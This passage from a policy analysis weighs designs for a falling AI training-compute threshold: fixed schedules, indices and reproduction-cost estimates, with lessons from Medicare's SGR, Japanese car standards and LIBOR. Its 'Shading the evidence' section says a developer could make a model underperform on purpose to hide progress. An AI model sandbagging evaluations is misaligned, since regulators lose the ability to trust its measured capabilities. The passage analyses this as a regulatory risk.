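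If overall progress doubled, a compute requirement that used to fall threefold a year would fall by 3^2.9, or about 23-fold, a year. With the 1.4-fold acceleration for all developers, it would fall about sevenfold. If the old rate was sixfold, a doubling of overall progress would imply a fall of more than 160-fold a year, which is hard to believe and a good reason not to put any of these conversions into a statute.

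The conversion assumes that the whole acceleration came from more efficient training and applies equally at every level of capability. But models may also score better because they work longer on each question, and a method that helps Anthropic's largest model with difficult programming tasks may do little for a developer trying to match an older model. METR did see estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress, but Bot Mutiny lists them among the evidence that Anthropic redacted. So the assessment suggests that faster gains in training efficiency at Anthropic are likely, but it doesn't give a rate that an agency could use.

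It is also a poor guide to some of the dangers a threshold might target. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. An index made up mostly of mathematics and programming tests could therefore lower the threshold too fast for other capabilities.

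*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, offers another reading of the same trend. It notes that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Both changes might come from large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic would have adopted later. In that case, each company's progress sped up once, and a fixed schedule with a corrected rate could work again.

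dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, which also fits the points METR published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone might fit a single step, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. An agency that could test only released models might therefore mistake an acceleration for a jump, and choose the wrong way to project its index.

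Whether the faster pace will last is just as uncertain. Cotra argues that researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so AI has to help them more and more merely to keep the new pace. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, after allowing for the extra computing power that Anthropic would have had reason to give its researchers. Tadepalli uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

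(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In this model, doubling the pace of progress takes 3.5 times the labour if research compute stays the same, or twice as much of both labour and compute. A shortage of chips could therefore slow progress even while AI kept making researchers more productive. But forecasts of AI's effect have already proved too low. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

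Suppose the acceleration continues, and the compute requirement falls threefold in 2027, sixfold in 2028 and twelvefold in 2029. The total fall is 216-fold, the same as three years at sixfold. The eight-month schedule again ends 9.5 times too lenient. A plain yearly index ends 29 times too lenient because it misses all of the last year's progress, which is the fastest. Projecting the latest year's rate forward reduces the index's error to 6.9 times. If the requirement falls 24-fold in 2030, the schedule is 81 times too lenient by the end of that year and the projected index about 10 times.

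A projected reproduction-cost threshold would lag as much as the index if its data were equally recent, but it would not accumulate error from k. At a twelvefold yearly rate, a k that is 20% too low doubles the index's error in little more than a year. Data on the reference model may well be older, though, since companies rarely aim for an old level of capability. At that rate, another six months of delay puts the threshold off by a further factor of 3.5, more than the factor of two the agency assumed for its estimate.

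The confidential reports on intermediate versions suggested earlier would largely solve this. A large model reaches R's level of capability partway through training, and the compute used up to that point gives a fresh, if somewhat high, estimate of the compute needed to reproduce R. If progress is accelerating, an agency with such reports would get the most accurate threshold by using the compute needed to reproduce R, projected forward and updated at least twice a year. An agency limited to public data would do better with a projected index updated equally often.

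## How far ahead developers and regulators can plan

Frequent re-estimates can keep a threshold accurate, but they make it harder to plan around. Developers and regulators want to know what the threshold will be when a training run starts, whether the law will cover a particular model, and whether the law will last.

### The threshold a year from now

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2027, and a developer is planning a run for January 2028, just after the next yearly update. The developer expects the compute needed for the target capability to fall by a factor of two to six by then.

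| Rule | Threshold to expect in January 2028 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-month schedule | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Yearly index, measured without error | 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ | 3 |
| Reproduction cost, each estimate off by up to a factor of two | 4.2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶ | 48 |

The last range is so wide because one estimate can be too high and the other too low. If the 2027 estimate is twice the true requirement and the 2028 estimate is half of it, the threshold falls by a factor four times as large as the requirement did. With the errors reversed, the threshold can rise. But 48 is a worst case. An agency that uses the same method every year will tend to repeat the same bias, and a constant bias does not widen the range. Planning is therefore easier if the agency rarely changes its method, even when a slightly better one is available.

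Many developers can plan despite some uncertainty about the threshold. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, their comments on a report that preceded SB 53, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) point out that companies' compute use differs by orders of magnitude, so most can tell which side of a threshold they are on. Under the index, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would clearly be exempt and a run of 10²⁶ would clearly be covered. Only developers planning a run between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to wait for the update. Under the reproduction-cost rule, even a developer planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could not be sure whether it would be covered.

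The regulator's workload varies less than the threshold does. In the forecast for the end of 2028, about twice as many models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP as exceed 10²⁶. If that ratio also holds for nearby tenfold steps, a 48-fold range in the threshold means only about a threefold range in the number of models above it.

### California's criteria

*California Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, part of SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The Department must consider how early a developer can determine whether a definition covers it (ideally before training), how simple that determination is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. It must also consult interested groups and follow any definition in federal law that is consistent with the act's purposes.

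| Design | Early determination | Simplicity | Outside verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Years ahead | Anyone can calculate the threshold | Anyone can check the threshold |
| Re-estimated index | Once the agency publishes the update | Easy to apply, but its derivation takes statistics | Good if the data and code are public |
| Reproduction cost | Once the agency publishes the estimate | Easy to apply, but its derivation takes capability tests | Good only if the agency relies on public models |

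The fixed schedule ranks first on every criterion. The index ranks second because outsiders can recalculate it more easily than the reproduction cost. The three designs differ little in simplicity, since under each one the developer only compares its own compute with one published number. An estimate of the reproduction cost would be most accurate if it drew on confidential reports, but outsiders could not then check it. No design solves the larger problem that outsiders cannot see how much compute a developer has used.

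Under a falling threshold, unlike a constant one, a small modification could also bring a model under the law even if its original training compute was well below the threshold. The California Department of Technology quotes the current definition, which counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications toward a model's compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2027, when the eight-month schedule puts the threshold at 5.9 × 10²⁵. In January 2029, when the threshold has fallen to 1.25 × 10²⁵, the developer fine-tunes the model with another 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If that 1% increase brings the model under the law, developers cannot know before training whether a model will stay exempt, but if later changes never count, they can keep upgrading an exempt model indefinitely.

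According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. As a compromise, a statute could apply the same fraction to a developer's own models. In the example, the developer could then add up to 10²⁵ FLOP before the model had to meet the new threshold.

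The California review under SB 53 produces only recommendations, so the threshold stays where it is unless legislators act. A public report and a legislative debate would give developers warning of a change, but the threshold is less predictable than a constant number suggests because legislators could change it by any amount. In the version of an earlier bill, SB 1047, summarised in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, subject to approval by a new board.

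### Medicare's Sustainable Growth Rate

Developers and regulators can rely on a schedule only as far as they can predict the politics around it. A well-known American failure of an automatic formula is the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR), which Congress adopted in 1997 to adjust doctors' pay under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. The SGR compared total spending on doctors' services since April 1996 with a target linked to economic growth. Fees rose faster if spending was below the target, but if it was above, the formula cut fees for every doctor until spending returned to the target.

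At first the formula raised doctors' fees, by 5.5% in 2000 and 5.0% in 2001, more than twice as fast as their costs rose (Congressional Research Service, *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System*). Then spending exceeded the target, and a 4.8% cut took effect in 2002. Congress never allowed another cut, and it passed 17 laws to override the formula between 2003 and April 2014 (Congressional Research Service, *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments*, 2015).

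| Period covered | Cut under the formula | Change Congress enacted | Override laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 4.4% | +1.4% | 1 |
| 2004–2005 | 4.5%, then 3.3% | +1.5% each year | 1 |
| 2006 | 4.4% | +0.2% | 1 |
| 2007 | 5.0% | 0 | 1 |
| 2008–2009 | 10.1% in January 2008, 10.6% in July | +0.5%, then +1.1% in 2009 | 2 |
| 2010 | 21.3% | 0, then +2.2% from June | 5 |
| 2011 | Not listed | 0 | 1 |
| 2012 | 27.4% | 0 | 2 |
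| 2013 | 26.5% | 0 | 1 |
| January 2014 to March 2015 | 20.1% | +0.5%, then 0 | 2 |

Three times in 2010, an override expired before Congress passed the next one. The third lapse lasted from 31 May to 25 June, and Congress had to make the new law retroactive. Another cut, of 21%, was due on 1 April 2015. President Obama signed the repeal on 16 April (Hahn and Blom, 2015, *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015*).

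To guard against sudden cuts, the formula spread each correction over several years and limited the yearly adjustment for missing the target to between −7% and +3%. But every override added to the excess spending that later cuts had to recover. From late 2006, Congress also required in each override that the formula set the next year's fees as if the override had never happened. That turned a series of limited cuts into one cut of 20% or more, which was even harder to accept.

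A compute threshold could build up the same kind of backlog of overdue cuts. If a legislature suspends the cuts for two years while the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the threshold would need a ninefold cut to return to the correct level, and more companies would have reason to oppose that cut.

The SGR also suggests why the merger threshold has caused so little trouble. That threshold usually rises, which frees companies from a duty. A falling compute threshold imposes duties on companies that know about them in advance and so have time to seek a postponement, which the people the threshold protects are less likely to notice. The comparison probably overstates the danger, though, because the SGR threatened every doctor's income at once, whereas each cut in a compute threshold affects only developers with models between the old and new values. A condition on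 company size would exempt many of those developers.

A compute rule would be more fragile in another respect. Budget forecasts assumed that the SGR's cuts would happen, so repealing it had an official cost. In July 2012 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that freezing fees for ten years would cost $273 billion, which helped keep the formula in law. Repealing a compute schedule would have no comparable budget cost.

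A formula can shape the bargaining even when legislators never let it operate. Brookings' *A primer on Medicare physician payment reform and the SGR* notes that fees generally rose more slowly than doctors' costs after about 2001, partly because Congress had to find savings to pay for its overrides of the SGR. Congress eventually replaced the formula with fixed updates written into the statute, as the American Medical Association's *History of Medicare Conversion Factor Under the SGR* records. The yearly fights continued even then. American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* describes later payment cuts that Congress could again avert only with a last-minute override.

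On this evidence, a fixed schedule is probably the most durable design, because its cuts are moderate and companies can see them years ahead. An index comes second and a reproduction-cost threshold third. Both can suddenly require a very large cut after a breakthrough, but a reproduction-cost threshold may also depend on a single disputed test. The ranking is uncertain because companies' positions change. OpenAI, for example, opposed SB 53 but later asked for a stronger law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

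### Making a moving threshold easier to plan for

Arnold and Bernardo list three main barriers to updating AI laws: fear of large or unpredictable changes, agencies overreaching, and agencies lacking expertise. They recommend reviews on known dates, advance notice, and limits on what an update may change. A statute can add a floor, protection for training runs already under way, and a default for when the agency publishes nothing. Most of these measures make the threshold less accurate. The table shows by what factor each could make it too high.

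| Device | If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' notice | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Limit of a fourfold cut per year | No cost | 1.5 after one year, 3.4 after three |
| Floor of 10²³ FLOP, starting from 10²⁶ | No cost for 6.3 years, then 3 times more each year | No cost for 3.9 years, then 6 times more each year |
| Threshold on the start date applies to a six-month run | Up to 1.7, for that run | Up to 2.4, for that run |
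| No estimate for a year, old threshold stays | 3 | 6 |
| No estimate for a year, threshold falls 2.5-fold anyway | 1.2 | 2.4 |

With a full year's notice, the developer in the first example would know exactly what it needs to know, but the threshold would be three to six times too high unless the agency projected its estimate forward. Three to six months is a more reasonable compromise for an index or a reproduction estimate, while a schedule needs no separate notice.

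A limit on how much the threshold can change at each update gives developers a guaranteed range for its next value. The limit causes no error while progress is slower than it allows, and after a single jump in progress the threshold can catch up over several updates. But if progress stays faster than the limit allows, the error grows every year. The limit should therefore allow faster change than any rate of progress that legislators think likely to last.

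A floor under the threshold mainly helps universities and small companies, which can ignore the law as long as their models stay below it. The European Commission uses 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, and says this is the typical training compute for a model with a billion parameters. A floor at that level would exempt most smaller models, but the threshold would stop following progress once it reached the floor.

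An exemption for a training run already under way should have a time limit, perhaps a year, so that a developer cannot keep extending the run to stay exempt. The EU allowed a longer transition for its rules on general-purpose models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Agencies miss deadlines, as the late biofuel requirements showed, so it matters what happens to the threshold when an update is late. If the old threshold stays in force, anyone who wants a lenient law benefits from delay. An automatic cut keeps the threshold more accurate if progress continues, and gives the agency's critics less reason to obstruct its work. If progress has stopped, though, it makes the threshold too strict.

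### A preset cut with periodic corrections

A statute could combine a schedule with a reproduction-cost estimate. In this example, the threshold falls threefold every 1 January. Every second year the agency also estimates the compute needed to match the reference model on 1 July, and divides it by √3 to allow for six more months at the preset rate. It publishes the result, Ĉ, by 1 October. The following January, the threshold closes two-thirds of the gap between its preset value, P, and Ĉ, measured on a logarithmic scale:

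T = P × (Ĉ / P)^(2/3).

The correction factor, (Ĉ / P)^(2/3), must stay between 1/3 and 3. The threshold never falls below 10²³ FLOP. The threshold in force when a training run starts applies to that run for up to a year. If the agency publishes nothing by 1 October, only the preset cut takes effect.

Suppose the threshold and the requirement both start at 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2027, and the requirement then falls sixfold a year, twice as fast as the preset cut.

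| 1 January | Preset value, P | Agency's estimate, Ĉ | Threshold | Compute actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2029 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 2030 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 2031 | 6.2 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²² |

For the 2029 update, the preset value is 2.8 times the estimate. Closing two-thirds of that gap means dividing the preset value by 2.8^(2/3), or about 2, so the threshold falls to half its preset value. In 2030 only the preset cut applies. For the 2031 update, the preset value is 5.7 times the estimate. The formula gives a further 3.2-fold cut, but the limit reduces it to threefold.

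The threshold is then 2.7 times too high, compared with 16 times without corrections. It is much less accurate just before an update. On the last day of 2030, it is 24 times too high, compared with 48 times without corrections. Splitting each preset cut into two half-yearly steps would reduce that error from 24 times to 14 times without making the threshold harder to predict. A projected index would still be far more accurate if the agency could measure progress well.

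The corrections also help when progress is slower than the preset rate. If the requirement falls only twofold a year, the threshold in January 2031 is 0.58 times the correct level, compared with 0.2 without corrections. Because each correction closes only two-thirds of the gap, an estimate that is twice the correct value raises the threshold by a factor of only 1.6, or less if the limit applies.

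The main benefit for planning is that developers and regulators know every second year's cut exactly. In a correction year, the threshold can stay the same or fall by up to ninefold. A developer planning in January 2028 for January 2029 would know that the threshold will be between 3.7 × 10²⁴ and 3.3 × 10²⁵, and would learn the exact figure three months ahead. That range is wider than the one expected under the index, but the law guarantees it regardless of how fast progress is.

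The same limit on corrections is a weakness if progress stops. A correction can cancel at most one of every two preset cuts, so the threshold would keep falling threefold every two years until it reached the floor or the legislature stepped in. Allowing larger upward corrections would solve this, but would also widen the range of possible thresholds.

This rule resembles the SGR, which also corrected gradually and within limits. The statute should therefore specify that the threshold restarts from its frozen value after any suspension and that the limit on corrections still applies. The threshold would stay too high for some years after a suspension, but companies would not face the whole accumulated cut at once.

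### Designating a dangerous model below the threshold

Each of these devices lets some dangerous models stay below the threshold for longer. For such cases, Article 51 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, however little compute it took to train. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The panel met for the second time on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

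The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute used, and the kinds of input and output. The developer's additional duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new evidence.

A law with a falling threshold could use the same power for distilled models, unusually efficient models, and narrow models such as the small model S, which was strong at coding but weak in biology. The agency could require a cybersecurity evaluation for S without lowering the threshold from 5 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²³ FLOP for everyone else.

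Developers then can't be sure that staying under the threshold exempts them. To reduce that uncertainty, the statute could tie designation to published tests, such as whether a model matches the reference model on a list of dangerous tasks, and give the developer time to comply before any penalty. It could also let a developer ask for a provisional ruling before training.

Designation cannot replace an accurate threshold, because the regulator must first learn that a model exists and what it can do. A short notice from developers whose models fall somewhat below the threshold would help. Designation also comes too late to prevent copying if the developer has already published the model's weights.

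## Strategic timing and gaming

The threshold on a given day determines who must pay for tests, audits and security, so people have reasons to push it up or down. A developer whose next model would be slightly above the lowered threshold gains if the cut is late or small. A larger developer, whose models the law covers at any plausible threshold, loses little from a cut and may gain if the cut brings a smaller rival under the law. An agency can also bias an estimate toward the result it prefers, as the EPA did with cellulosic biofuel.

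Each design gives these parties different ways to gain an advantage. Under a fixed schedule, a developer can't change the threshold through what it reports, but it can time its work around the scheduled reductions. A re-estimated index depends on data, so companies can influence which results the agency sees. A reproduction-cost threshold may depend on a single reference model, which gives companies reason to contest the choice of model, the equivalence test and any evidence that someone has matched the model cheaply.

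### A training run that straddles a cut

Suppose the eight-month schedule lowers the threshold every six months, from 5.9 × 10²⁵ to 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 1 January 2028 and then to 2.1 × 10²⁵ on 1 July. A developer starts a run on 1 November 2027, finishes it on 1 May 2028 and releases the model on 1 August. The table shows the outcome for runs of three sizes.

| Date that counts | Threshold | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
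|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| End | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Release | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Covered | Covered |

If the threshold is set by the date training starts, the developer knows its legal position before it spends anything, but it gains by starting early, perhaps before its methods are ready. If the end date counts, it gains by finishing early, and a hardware failure that delays the run by a week could change its legal status. Using the release date creates the worst incentive. A developer with a finished model of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could escape the law by releasing it in June instead of August, and would probably cut its safety tests short to do so. A release-date rule also misses models that a company uses internally and never releases.

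*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* quotes a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, which would have applied to "any ongoing or planned activities" to train a covered model. A developer could not have escaped that rule by shifting the start of a training run by a few weeks. The EU AI Act counts compute cumulatively, so a model's total can keep growing until its release.

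Developers gain more by moving a date when each cut in the threshold is larger. With monthly cuts on the eight-month schedule, a developer that acts just before a cut can use only 9% more compute, and few companies would rearrange a large training run for that. Even with small cuts, the rule still has to specify whether the start of training or the release date counts. The two dates in this example are nine months apart, and a threshold that falls smoothly would still drop 2.2-fold in that time.

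Developers can also time their training runs around a cut under an index or a reproduction-cost rule. The notice period helps them plan, but it also gives them time to bring a run forward before the lower threshold takes effect. Developers whose own results will cause a cut are best placed to predict it before it is announced.

A workable rule would apply the threshold in force when a training run starts, but only if the developer has registered the run in advance with its planned compute and end date. If the developer later exceeded the planned compute, the whole run would fall under the threshold in force at that time. Developers could still start a run earlier to get a higher threshold, but they could not start a small run early and then expand it under that threshold.

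### Clustering just below the line

When duties change suddenly at a cut-off, companies tend to place their products just on the favourable side of it. The US Gas Guzzler Tax, for example, rises in steps as a car's fuel economy gets worse. A car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon owes nothing, and one rated slightly lower owes $1,000. Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found in *Car notches* that carmakers responded to the steps in this tax and in the mandatory fuel-economy labels by adjusting their ratings just enough to qualify for the better treatment.

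When Japan introduced new weight cut-offs in its fuel-economy standards in 2009, car versions clustered at the new weights, as they had at the old ones. The standards let heavier cars use more fuel, and the limit relaxes in steps as weight rises, so a carmaker can get an easier target by adding a little weight. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. At each cut-off they found more than twice as many versions as at the surrounding weights. By fitting a smooth curve to the rest of the distribution and counting the excess at the cut-offs, they estimated that carmakers had made about 10% of vehicles heavier because of the rule, by 110 kg on average. Heavier cars do more harm to other people in a crash, and Ito and Sallee put the loss at around $1 billion a year.

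Developers could respond to a compute threshold in the same way, and it would cost them little. Heim and Koessler are right that, with fixed methods, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, but close to the threshold the loss is tiny. With the average return to compute in the Rosetta Stone paper, 0.168, making a run 10% smaller lowers capability by

0.168 × ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.018

on that paper's scale. Frontier capability was rising by 0.55 a year, so the developer gives up about 12 days of progress. Halving the run costs about two and a half months, which some companies would still accept to avoid an expensive duty.

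The evidence from Japanese cars applies only partly to compute thresholds. Extra weight made the cars burn more fuel, which worked against the purpose of the law, whereas a developer who shrinks a training run to stay under a threshold gets a slightly less capable model. The harm comes if the developer then makes up the difference with methods that the official compute count leaves out.

Clustering would also be much harder to detect among AI models, because there are so few. Suppose that twelve models a year fall within a factor of ten below the threshold, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About one of them would land within 20% of the threshold by chance. Three or more would do so in about one year in ten, even if no developer were trying to stay just under the threshold. Before accusing anyone of gaming, an agency would have to combine several years of data, comparing each model with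 the threshold that applied to it.

Adding duties in stages as compute increases would reduce gaming more than trying to catch offenders would. A law could require a short notice at a third of the threshold, basic tests at the threshold and outside evaluation at three times the threshold. A developer would then gain less by staying just below any one of them, and the agency would learn from the notices which models fall just below the main threshold.

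### The reward for keeping a better method secret

Economists first studied this problem in planned economies, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described how a manager has to weigh the reward for good results now against more ambitious targets later. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, analysed how firms produce less than they could to avoid those targets. In their model the planner cannot commit to a procedure for revising targets, so it cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns.

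Tirole and Laffont (1988) studied a regulator that observes a firm's cost or profit in one period and rewrites the terms for the next. Only the firm knows how efficient it is. Efficient firms have so much to lose by revealing their efficiency that many behave like inefficient ones, so the regulator learns little.

An agency that lowers a threshold whenever someone shows it a more efficient method gives laboratories a reason to hide such methods. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to match the reference model with a third of the compute that anyone else needs. If it discloses the result, a threshold based on the least compute shown to reproduce the model falls by two-thirds, and may then cover the laboratory's own smaller models. A threshold tied to the geometric mean of efficiency gains across ten developers would fall by only about 10%, and one tied to the mean across four would fall by about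 24%. A fixed schedule would not change unless legislators rewrote it. The incentive for secrecy is therefore strongest under the reproduction-based threshold, which is also the design that responds best to a sudden jump in progress.

The theory needs some adjustment for AI because a laboratory can keep a method secret and still sell the models it makes with it, whereas a factory that produced less also earned less. Competition also gives laboratories good reason to keep looking for better methods, so a ratchet would probably reduce what they disclose much more than what they discover. They already hide their methods from rivals, and nobody seems to have measured how much a falling threshold would add to that secrecy.

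Japan's fuel standards contain a ratchet of this kind. For each weight class, the government sets the new standard as a percentage improvement over the most efficient conventional car then on sale. That car's maker would have had an easier target if it had held back on efficiency, but Ito and Sallee did not examine whether any company did so.

A company may also want a stricter standard. In Puller's (2006) model of innovation in an industry with a few large firms, a firm that shows it can do better faces a tougher standard but also raises its rivals' costs. The firm's incentive to influence the standard depends on which effect is larger. Suppose a laboratory could prompt a cut in the compute threshold by revealing its method to the agency. The cut would cost it $12 million in new duties on its own smaller models, but would burden a rival enough to shift $8 million of profit to the laboratory.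 The laboratory would lose $4 million overall, so it would keep the method secret. If the law already covered all its models, it would gain $8 million by revealing the method.

This has happened with ordinary products. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of domestic health and safety standards, shows how companies sought and obtained stricter rules on their own products through the scientific information they chose to provide. Such information need not be false. Anthropic's support for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP does not fit this pattern well, because the company expects the change to affect it more than most competitors. But an agency that relies on volunteered information will tend to learn of a new method only when someone gains by reporting it, perhaps long after developers began to use it.

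### Shading the evidence

Test scores are easier to manipulate than compute. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer might be able to adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark without much effect on what the model can do. A company that wanted measured progress to look slow could leave its most efficient models out of the data or deliberately make a model underperform. On the Rosetta Stone scale, a shortfall of 0.05 equals about a month of frontier progress and would hide a 1.3-fold gain in efficiency. Under a reproduction-cost rule, an even smaller shortfall could make a model that matches the reference model appear to fall short of it.

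Developers may have a reason to score low on the official tests, but they also like to advertise high scores. An agency could compare a model's official results with those its developer publishes, and ask for an explanation if the official ones are much lower. The two incentives might partly cancel out in an index, but the agency couldn't know by how much.

Under a reproduction-cost rule, a company that wants a lenient law would argue for a strong reference model and a demanding equivalence test. In the example of the small model that was good at coding but weak in biology, the choice of equivalence test alone changed the threshold about sixfold. If the old threshold stays in force during a dispute, a company might even contest a match that it expects the agency to uphold.

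The London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, is a well-documented case of companies skewing the data behind a benchmark. It was meant to reflect what large banks would pay to borrow from each other, and HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) estimates that contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to it. For the dollar rate, 16 banks each submitted a figure every day, and the rate was the average of the middle eight.

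Traders at Barclays, whose profits depended on LIBOR, asked the colleagues who made the bank's LIBOR submissions for higher or lower figures. The *Final Notice* (2012) from the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, counts at least 173 such requests for dollar LIBOR between January 2005 and May 2009. The regulator compared 111 of them with the bank's submissions. In about 70% of cases the submission was consistent with the request, in 14% it was not, and the rest were unclear. Traders had reason to ask for even very small changes. One mentioned contracts worth about 80 billion resetting on a single day, and on three-month dollar contracts of that size, each hundredth of a percentage point is worth about $2 million.

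Dropping the extreme figures did not prevent manipulation. Some traders wanted the Barclays figure to be extreme enough to be discarded, because that changed which other figures remained. They also made at least 63 requests to traders at other banks, mostly about EURIBOR, the equivalent euro rate. During the financial crisis, Barclays lowered its LIBOR submissions to avoid press reports that it was having trouble borrowing. The FSA fined the bank £59.5 million, and the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, imposed a $200 million penalty (CFTC, 2012).

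Criminal cases against individual traders were harder to sustain. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed two traders' convictions for conspiracy to defraud (*R v Hayes; R v Palombo*). A rate submission was a matter of opinion and often meant choosing from a range of defensible rates, so a trader's self-interest did not automatically make it false. The jury should have decided whether each figure was the submitter's genuine opinion, but the trial judges had treated that as a question of law. The court added that there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Tom Hayes, the trader in the LIBOR case.

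A developer's training compute is much easier to check than a LIBOR submission, because chip records can confirm it. The compute needed to match a reference model is hard to check, as LIBOR submissions were, because experts could honestly defend estimates that differ by a factor of two. A statute should therefore require developers to submit records and leave the estimating to the agency. Developers also have less immediate reason to cheat, because they would benefit from misreporting only when the next threshold took effect, whereas a LIBOR trader could profit the same day. But dollar LIBOR had 16 contributors, and perhaps only three or four laboratories have data on the most efficient methods.

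### Matching safeguards to openings

| Opening | Safeguard | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a run across a cut | Advance registration and small steps | Developers can still start early |
| Training just below the threshold | Duties that begin in stages | Clusters are hard to tell from chance |
| Withholding an efficient method | Compulsory confidential reports, with audits | Methods that no reportable run has used |
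| Shading test scores | Unpublished tests and comparison with public results | Shortfalls too small to separate from noise |
| Disputing an estimate to delay a cut | A provisional threshold during the dispute | Lobbying for a suspension |

Companies may volunteer only the evidence that suits them, so reporting should be compulsory for every training run above, say, a tenth of the threshold, including failed runs and runs for internal models. The Wheatley Review similarly recommended that regulators be able to compel banks to take part in LIBOR if necessary, because a benchmark with too few contributors becomes unreliable.

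The reports should stay confidential, because publication would give companies another reason not to report honestly. Lifland and colleagues' plan for slowing AI development would require companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute, partly to discourage them from using it to advance capabilities. An agency that wants to learn about efficient methods needs companies to have a reason to reveal them. Even delaying publication can help. HM Treasury recommended withholding each bank's LIBOR submission for at least three months, because banks could use one another's recent figures to estimate how much their own would move the average.

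Averaging limits the influence of any one report but reduces accuracy. Suppose five developers can match the reference model with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Reports | Lowest figure | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All five are honest | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| The most efficient developer reports 6 instead of 2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| The least efficient developer reports 0.5 instead of 6 | 5 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁴ |

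A false report moves the median by a quarter, while it can raise the lowest figure by half or cut it to a quarter of its true value. The lowest figure still suits a safety filter better, provided an auditor confirms it before it counts, because the median is twice as high even when all the reports are honest. Using a median is less of a disadvantage for an index that draws on many models.

Unpublished tests make it harder to train a model for a particular score, whether high or low. The agency should also avoid estimating a separate threshold for an area where it has very few results. HM Treasury's review of LIBOR similarly proposed cutting the published rates from 150 to as few as 20, because banks did too little lending in the categories behind the other rates to support a figure.

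Outside auditors would need access to chip records, training logs and the models themselves, much as METR had access to some private data at Anthropic. The LIBOR review proposed a first external audit six months after the new code of conduct took effect, then one every two or three years. Audits would need to be more frequent here, because a compute requirement that falls threefold a year would fall 9- to 27-fold over two or three years. An audit before each update to the threshold would be more useful, even if it covered only the few reports that could change the threshold.

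Auditors also have to know what they are looking for. The FSA's internal auditors later reviewed 97,000 documents in detail to see what the regulator had known about banks that understated their LIBOR submissions. According to the FSA's successor, the FCA, only 26 referred to the practice or could have been read as referring to it. AI companies that own their chips would be the hardest to audit, because no outside supplier of computing time holds a second set of records.

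## Whether a self-updating threshold is lawful

A legislature that writes 10²⁶ FLOP into a statute decides for itself which models the law covers. If it lets an agency or a formula set the number, it gives up part of that decision, which lawyers call delegation. Most constitutions allow delegation only within limits, because voters can remove legislators who make bad law but have less control over officials and none over a statistic.

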